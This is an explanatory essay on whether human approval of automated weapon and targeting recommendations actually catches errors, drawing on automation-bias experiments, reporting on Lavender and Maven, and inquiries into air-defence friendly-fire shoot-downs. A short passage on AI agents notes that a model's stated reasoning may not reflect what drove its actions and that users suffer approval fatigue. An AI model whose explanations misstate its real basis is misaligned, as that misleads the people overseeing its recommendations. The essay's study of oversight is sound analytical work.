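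Partly automated cars offer a partial check, since their drivers also supervise a machine and may have to intervene within seconds. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and others did not. The difficulty of supervising a machine evidently depends a good deal on the task, so rules for one kind of system should not be based on a figure from another.

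Armed forces could test the assumption by putting serving crews in simulators of their own consoles for full four-hour watches and planting an occasional mistake, such as a returning friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled a missile. Half the watches would use automatic mode with a veto, and half would require the crew to approve each launch. Crews would not know whether their watch included a mistake or when it would come.

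The trial would have to count the correct attacks that the crew stopped as well as the mistakes. Suppose ten of a system's 1,000 engagements are wrong. A crew that stops 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones prevents eight mistakes, but also stops the ship from firing at about 20 real missiles. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the missiles and the mistakes would have hit.

A study of manageable size could give a useful answer. By the usual statistical standards, about 40 planted mistakes in each mode would be enough to distinguish crews that stop 80% of them from crews that stop 50%. With one mistake per four-hour watch, the two modes together would take 80 watches, or 320 hours in the simulator. Using a different crew each time would be better, because a crew that has just caught one mistake will be looking for the next.

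If crews supervising a weapon in automatic mode stopped nearly all its mistakes without blocking many correct launches, the Pentagon would have good reason to treat supervised defences more leniently. If they stopped only a few, automatic mode might still be worth having against missiles, but officials would have to judge it on how often the weapon is wrong when nobody intervenes.

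## Do people check what a machine recommends?

When a weapon needs an operator's approval for each attack, the approval prevents mistaken attacks only if the operator looks at the evidence first. An operator who approves every recommendation delays the attacks and signs off on them, but doesn't stop any mistaken ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the lack of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an attack on a bus that a program has labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not report it. An approver can make both errors at once, by accepting the wrong target and overlooking a family car beside it that the program did not mark.

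### The flight simulator experiment

The best-known test is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that told them when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response. The researchers warned this half that the computer could be wrong, but that the gauges were always right. Aviation Today (2000) reported the main results:

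- When the computer failed to mention an event, its users missed it 41% of the time. Students without the computer missed only 3% of the same events.
- When the computer gave a wrong prompt, its users followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

The students with the computer still did better overall. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, Skitka says they averaged about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right than the others on the 88 events where the computer was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. An army that measured only overall accuracy would count such an aid as a success and might not notice that users followed two-thirds of its wrong prompts.

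The students thought the computer's prompts were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Evidently people can fail to check a machine's prompt even when they have doubts about the machine. Students who felt the computer had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Professionals made similar errors. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false warning of an engine fire. Beforehand, researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, but afterwards they wrote that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

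### Advice about targets

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested computer advice on a task closer to targeting. In a simulation, eighteen people chose which enemy targets to engage and which friendly units to use. In one version the computer only organised the information, and in three others it recommended engagements. The computer was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

Correct advice made people faster. When the 80% reliable computer was wrong, people made worse choices if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With the 60% reliable computer, both kinds of help led to worse choices. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee correct recommendations should give users tools to inspect the raw data.

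Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. The device signals the target and reports a friend if a transponder answers. If nothing answers, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Twenty-four people used a simulated version whose reliability varied, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was. That half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others as the reliability changed. Such adjustment matters because a soldier should treat "unknown" differently when nine in ten unknowns are enemies than when six in ten are.

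Experiments with real soldiers and live ammunition are rare. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification device while wearing goggles that reduced their vision. The device was correct either 100% or 60% of the time. Both its reliability and the goggles made a significant difference.

Following an imperfect machine is often the right choice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues asked people to identify which of six simulated ships was behaving in a hostile way. When a program highlighted the most likely one, people often accepted its suggestion and became faster and more accurate. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to prove automation bias, because researchers also have to show that people agree when the machine is wrong and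 they could have discovered the error.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulated drone missions in which a robot gave participants random advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

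| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% with a machine that only displayed text. They were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests some caution about killing.

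These experiments measured how readily people defer to a machine when they cannot check its advice, which makes the results less damning than they look. The symbol was no longer visible, and participants' average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 out of 100. Online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who half remembers a symbol has some reason to defer to a robot presented as able to process images, even if it is also presented as fallible. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures. But a commander who sees only a labelled dot on a map, much like the participants, has no way to check what the machine recommends.

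People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned whether it understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Such comments are weak evidence of what people would do, since the pilots in the engine fire trials also expressed more caution in writing than they had shown in the simulator. This wariness might not extend to targeting software, which usually presents its output as recognition, such as "enemy vehicle", rather than as a moral judgement.

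### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

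People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that they learn its limits as they find out more. The pattern fits that explanation, but the differences are modest.

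In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed 14% of their answers and the civilians 23%. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians.

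Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people rely on AI appropriately, though they say they cannot prove it. One reason for doubt is that the cadets were much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, about what they would have scored by guessing, which gave them good reason to take advice. The cadets also answered three years later, in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Armies could still learn from this to choose reviewers who can do the identification themselves.

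### Lavender

The most disputed account of target review in practice concerns Lavender, software the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to the article, the army began relying on the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% of them were correct.

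If this is accurate, the review could not have caught most of the errors. Checking whether the target was a man would reveal when the software had marked a woman by mistake, but not when it had marked a male rescue worker as a fighter. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

The Israeli military rejected the account. The Cove reports that the military acknowledged Lavender's existence but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military called the article's figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems were designed to help human analysts, not replace them. It also told the Guardian that analysts had to examine each target independently.

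Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the story about decisions in seconds was probably wrong. On their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, analysts might have checked each target properly, but against a low standard.

Neither side's evidence settles how the reviews worked. Six officers can describe what they saw but not how common it was, and a rule requiring analysts to examine each target does not show that they did so under pressure. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file could resolve much of the dispute, but the military does not appear to have published any.

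An army needs a clear procedure for reviewing names, but the time each review takes determines whether anyone can follow it. The Cove puts less weight on time, arguing that the lack of a clear procedure matters more than whether officers had 20 seconds or 200. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, which five people could finish in a week. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, or more than three weeks for 100 people working eight hours a day. An army that wants the longer review has to assign the people before it starts using the list.

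### AI-supported targeting in Iran

Even less is public about how American forces reviewed targets in the 2026 war with Iran, though it is fairly clear that they used AI on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, write that US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System. The system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

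Before the war, 20 people in an American army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison of output does not show how carefully the 20 people checked the software's work, and the larger staff may have caught mistakes that a smaller one would miss.

The public accounts do not report how long reviewers spent on each Iranian target, what evidence they examined or what share of recommendations they rejected. Defense Secretary Hegseth's assurance that humans make the decisions does not answer these questions, because it would be true even if reviewers approved every recommendation.

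Careful review was possible despite the pace of the strikes, at least for targets that do not move. American forces reportedly hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking each one for an extra ten minutes would have taken 167 hours of work, which 21 people could have done in one eight-hour shift.

### Approving the work of AI agents

Office workers and programmers now face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves and ask for permission for some of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users see so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and it does not measure how common the problem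 is.

Some studies suggest that people often use shortcuts instead of checking. Experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. An officer could similarly think a target is well supported because its file lists eight intelligence reports, even if all eight are based on one intercepted phone call.

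Language models create another difficulty because they can explain their recommendations in persuasive prose. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. If a model recommends a target and also writes the summary that the commander reads, the summary is not independent evidence for the recommendation. The commander needs the original images and reports, or a summary by someone who has read them.

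Programmers, unlike military reviewers, can usually undo a bad change, so quick approval is often sensible for them. A targeting team has lawyers, formal procedures and a strong reason to be careful. But a long series of mostly correct recommendations could tire both groups.

### Designs that improve checking

Showing the evidence before the advice should help, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. An analyst could look at the image, record "lorry" or "launcher", and only then see the software's label. This is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants answered before hearing from the robot and still changed their answers in most cases where it disagreed. An analyst who disagrees with the software needs to be able to look at the image again, and the attack should wait until someone has resolved the disagreement.

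Other designs make people think before they accept an answer, for example by showing the advice only on request. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance on AI in a task about planning healthy meals. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An army that chose its software by asking operators what they liked might therefore pick a design that does less to prevent overreliance.

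Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that telling people how reliable the machine is also helps. A vague warning does little. Skitka's students knew that the computer could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong prompts. A useful statement would be specific, such as "in tests over snow, one in five of these labels was wrong". *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that greater transparency helped people use automated advice more accurately, but feedback to correct their level of trust did not.

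Simple reminders and a second person may achieve less than armies expect. Skitka ran another experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The computer again gave six wrong prompts. Adding a partner, displaying the word "Verify" with every prompt, and telling students that they must verify each one made no significant difference to the errors. Only training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after the normal instructions, but the training did not reduce errors of omission.

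That supports the training many governments have already promised. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that urges them to train personnel to reduce automation bias. But even after the best training in Skitka's experiment, students followed 43% of the wrong prompts, so training cannot replace better design.

A second reviewer might still help, despite the result for pairs. The students in Skitka's pairs shared one screen, and the second student was also doing multiplication problems. Two analysts would be more independent if they judged the evidence separately, without seeing the software's label or each other's answer. This would double the work, so an army might reserve it for attacks near civilians.

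The Cove proposes several checks for Australian units. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence and the source of the data, and the commander repeats each item. This could reveal missing information, but it also draws attention to the machine's answer. In a more promising check, a legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", which would at least show the commander if the unit has no such evidence.

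These checks take time. In The Cove's hypothetical scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer gets 30 of them. The proposed script has five questions, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so it is unclear how much the time limit mattered. A sensible way to set a minimum time is to measure how long trained analysts need to find planted errors in realistic files. If most of them need four minutes, a procedure that allows 90 seconds gives them too little time to find the errors.

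### Data that would reveal a formality

A writer in War on the Rocks suggests monitoring the people who work with military AI as well as the AI itself, as some cars monitor whether the driver is paying attention. Software could automatically record much of the data needed to do this for target approvals.

The time spent on each case can show that a review did not happen. If reading a file takes two minutes and the typical approval takes 20 seconds, reviewers are not reading it. Long times are weaker evidence that a review did happen, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. Better evidence is whether reviewers opened the original images and whether they spent longer on ambiguous cases.

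The rejection rate sets an upper limit on how many errors reviewers catch. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A low rate is harmless if the software is almost always right, so the army also needs an independent estimate of the software's error rate. A high rate does not prove that reviewers are careful either. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

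| Reviewer | Total rejected | Wrong recommendations caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Examines the evidence | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The last two have the same rejection rate, but only one is useful. The army can't tell them apart unless it knows which recommendations were wrong. It can plant some errors, such as a file in which the image shows a school bus and the label says "missile launcher". A team that approves all of 30 planted errors very probably catches fewer than one in ten such errors. The planted errors should resemble the ones the software makes, and the system must prevent any planted target from reaching a weapon.

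The army could also hide the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases. If reviewers approve 98% of targets when they see it and 70% of similar targets when they do not, many approvals depend on the recommendation rather than the evidence in the file.

An army could publish these rates without identifying any target. The US Senate committee's draft bill would require the military to record targeting data, but investigators would also need to know what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and whether the reviewer had ever said no.

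## What accidents with air defences show

Air defence crews have shot down several friendly and civilian aircraft by mistake, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of these accidents almost second by second. A person decided to fire in most of them, so they are evidence about human approval as well as about machines.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis radar detected the plane 87 km away. About seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board. The captain had turned the firing key himself, so the missiles were not fired automatically.

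The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending a code of the type civilian aircraft use. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

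The misidentification began with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which queries an aircraft's transponder by radio and receives a code in reply. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his IFF panel stayed set to the airport's range for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. The panel probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply matched a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced an F-14 and a colleague labelled the airliner as one on the large screens. The ship's main computer never recorded the military code for the airliner.

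Shortly before the launch, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the crew member might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console, and the captain's large screens could not display altitude in real time.

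Some people doubted the identification. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate Sides, about 33 km away, the captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because of the path it would take past his ship.

The captain of the Vincennes had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he concentrated on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell to the floor.

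The Pentagon removed most of the rules of engagement from the published report. The remaining text says that a captain's main duty was to defend his ship from attack or the threat of imminent attack. Commanders did not have to wait to be shot at, a point Washington had stressed after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The Vincennes captain's superior agreed to the engagement but told him to warn the aircraft first. The ship sent repeated warnings on military and civilian emergency channels and got no reply. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian channel, and the inquiry found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

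Fogarty concluded that the crew had followed the rules and that nobody had been negligent. He blamed stress and lack of time, and said Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a battle. The released text does not discuss whether the cruiser was in Iranian waters. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American association of diplomats, says it was. If so, Iran's share of the blame looks smaller.

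Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain probably would have fired anyway, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and he would have had to treat it the same way. On Crowe's view, a more accurate crew would not necessarily have prevented the accident, because the ship's default for unknown aircraft was enough to cause it.

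### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 believed what its computer displayed. The jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait, but the battery's screen showed it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. Its missile killed the pilot and navigator.

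The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

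The rules also contributed to the accident, because they did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real missile could have died while waiting.

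A safeguard introduced after this accident contributed to the next one. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready", which gave commanders time for a second look.

Radar interference created a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

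Hawley does not say how long the officer had. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. He is not neutral, having warned the Army about automatic mode years earlier, but his account shows a flaw in the safeguard. Ordering a launcher back to ready had become the decision to fire, and the officer who gave the order did not realise it.

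The Defense Science Board (2005), a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board found that the largely automatic procedure, though suited to a heavy missile attack, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the main IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

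How safe Patriot looks depends on whether friendly fire is measured per engagement or per sortie. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calculates that two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Those two shoot-downs amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. An army deciding when to let Patriot fire needs the rate per engagement, while a pilot deciding whether to fly past a battery cares more about the rate per sortie.

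### Hawley's findings on crew training

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human causes of the Patriot accidents. The study began when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence school's base at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was also worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation".

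Hawley traces that trust to Patriot's history. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode. But ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to control each step, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army became very confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

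The remaining training focused on ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them. Hawley adds that the Army measured success by "rote drills", so a crew could pass by following the steps correctly without having to question the computer.

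Hawley concludes that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls. Such a crew does not have "positive human control" as *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines it, because the decision to shoot or hold fire has to come from conscious problem-solving, not from simply accepting the system's recommendation. The paper also quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

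Longer training would not have been enough by itself. The British inquiry considered the crew that hit the Tornado fully trained, but its training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. If a crew practises 200 drills and the target is hostile every time, it will learn to fire quickly, but not to recognise a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Replacing 20 of those drills with false alarms might teach it more than adding another 200 with hostile targets.

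The Army has made some of the changes Hawley wanted. It added checks on engagement decisions, and instructors now use cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classification. But in 2017 he wrote that training was still too short, that operators moved to other jobs before they became expert, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

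Hawley's conclusions are more convincing because he warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. He could not predict when an accident would happen or how many there would be, and no comparison shows that better training would have prevented either shoot-down. He still supports automatic operation against large missile attacks, and he describes the risk of requiring crews to ask before firing. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, but fortunately Iraq fired no more of them.

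### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq and expected retaliation. A few hours later an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran eventually admitted that the unit had mistaken the plane for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

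The unit was a mobile launcher with its own radar. Its crew had to align the system with north for the screen to show each aircraft's true direction, but they misaligned it. Iran put the error at 107 degrees in its first detailed report, in July 2020, according to DW, and at 105 in its final report. With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft to the south-east, at a bearing of 140, would appear in the south-west, at 245. A Canadian government team concluded in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that the airliner would probably have seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq instead of Tehran's main airport.

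The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Under Iran's rules, he needed his superiors' approval to fire. He got no answer and fired two missiles anyway. Iran's investigators blamed the misalignment, the failed communication and the decision to fire without authorisation, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

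A Revolutionary Guard commander said soon after the crash that the operator had ten seconds to decide whether to fire. But there was much more time to correct the unit's alignment. The Canadian team found that the unit had been deployed, and had probably been working, for six hours without the operator noticing the error. The team thought he should have detected it.

Other Iranians had the information the operator needed. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the airliner's transponder was working and air traffic control was receiving its signals. A military coordination centre had access to the flight's details, but *Command and Control Failures*, another part of the Canadian report, points out that Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the missile unit. Iran's final report concentrated on the operator but gave no information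 about his training or supervision.

Following the rule would have saved the airliner, because an operator who got no answer from headquarters was not allowed to fire. But it required an operator who believed a missile was coming to wait for permission, with no sign that anyone had heard him. The system apparently let him fire without permission, so the rule depended entirely on his restraint.

### USS Gettysburg

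On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking American ships. An F/A-18 was about to land on the carrier when the cruiser's crew misidentified it as a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired. The jet's pilot at first assumed the American missile was heading for a Houthi weapon, then saw the missile turn towards the jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both people on board ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at another F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

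Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators found the crew had trusted information from the ship's technology too much. People at several levels had missed warning signs or failed to voice concerns. But the investigators put most of the blame on the captain, who had a poor grasp of the situation. They judged his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to the crew.

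The inquiry also criticised the lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late for it to prevent the shot. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), investigators acknowledged the pressure of constant combat but still considered the accident preventable.

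The Navy was much harder on the captain of the Gettysburg than on the captain of the Vincennes, whom Fogarty found to have acted prudently. Both commanded Aegis cruisers, were under attack and mistook harmless aircraft for threats. One difference is that the Gettysburg shot at jets from its own carrier, and its crew should have been able to follow the jets' movements. The Navy may also now expect a captain to question the information he gets from his crew and equipment, whereas Fogarty accepted that a captain in battle has to rely on his team.

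### Friendly fire in the 2026 Gulf fighting

Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E jets over Kuwait early in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Congressional Research Service figures cited in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) describes it as a Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident. No published inquiry appears to establish what the people who fired saw on their screens or how automated their weapons were, so the incident provides little evidence so far about human control.

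The latest case involved aircraft rather than a ship or a ground-based air defence. An American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary military assessment quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way.

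### Good data and bad data

| Aircraft hit | What the machine showed | What the crew believed | Time | Rules | Main causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code, and one stray military code | An F-14 descending to attack | 3 min 40 s | Followed, according to the inquiry | Stress, lack of time and Iran's conduct |
| British Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | About 1 min | Followed | Eight factors, including broad criteria, training and faulty IFF |
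| US F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A ballistic missile; the officer thought he was only preparing to fire | Unknown | The order was not meant to launch anything | Failure to abort, according to the Army board; training and misplaced trust, according to Hawley |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong direction | An American missile | 10 s, according to a commander | Broken: the operator had no permission | Misalignment, failed communication and unauthorised firing |
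| US F/A-18, 2024 | Information the crew trusted too much | A Houthi missile | About 5 min for the whole episode | The captain's decision was not reasonable or prudent | The captain's judgement, weak support from the crew and poor joint training |

The crew of the Vincennes overrode good data, whereas the crews that shot down the Tornado and flight 752, and the crew of the Gettysburg, accepted bad data. In the case of flight 752, a person had caused the error in the data. The officer in the other Patriot accident also believed a false track, but his decisive mistake was misunderstanding what his order would do.

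It is hard to draw a simple rule about trusting machines from these accidents. The Aegis crew might have spared Iran Air 655 if they had trusted their computer more, but the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado partly because they trusted theirs. Full automation would not have reliably prevented the accidents either. A Patriot battery firing by itself would still have classified the Tornado as a missile. An automatic Aegis would have spared the airliner if its rules required a descending target, but not if they covered any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran.

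Better information was often close by. The Vincennes had the airliner's altitude on its consoles, and the headquarters of the battery that shot down the Tornado had a wider picture of the sky. In Tehran the coordination centre had access to the flight's details, and the jet that the Gettysburg hit was returning to the carrier the cruiser was protecting. Agreement among a crew could not replace such a source. Several people on the Vincennes believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may have been repeating one man's mistake.

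Consulting another source takes time and working communications. A battery's crew with a minute to decide could have asked headquarters about one approaching aircraft if they had had a good link. For an operator with only ten seconds, commanders would have had to send the airport's departures before any target appeared.

### Errors that never reach an inquiry

Accident records are a poor guide to how often human supervision works, because an inquiry usually begins only after supervision has failed. Suppose one system's computer wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft as hostile and its crew stops 98 of the attacks, while another system's computer makes two such errors and its crew stops neither attack. Each system has shot down two friendly aircraft, so their accident records look the same.

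Errors that people catch seldom become public. The Vincennes report is unusual because it includes figures on ordinary operations. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges in the month before the accident, only two of them to commercial aircraft. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one local control centre in one week that July. Crews evidently left nearly all airliners alone, though the figures do not show how often someone corrected a false identification. Even a challenge could be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight followed an American frigate's instruction to turn and almost collided with another airliner.

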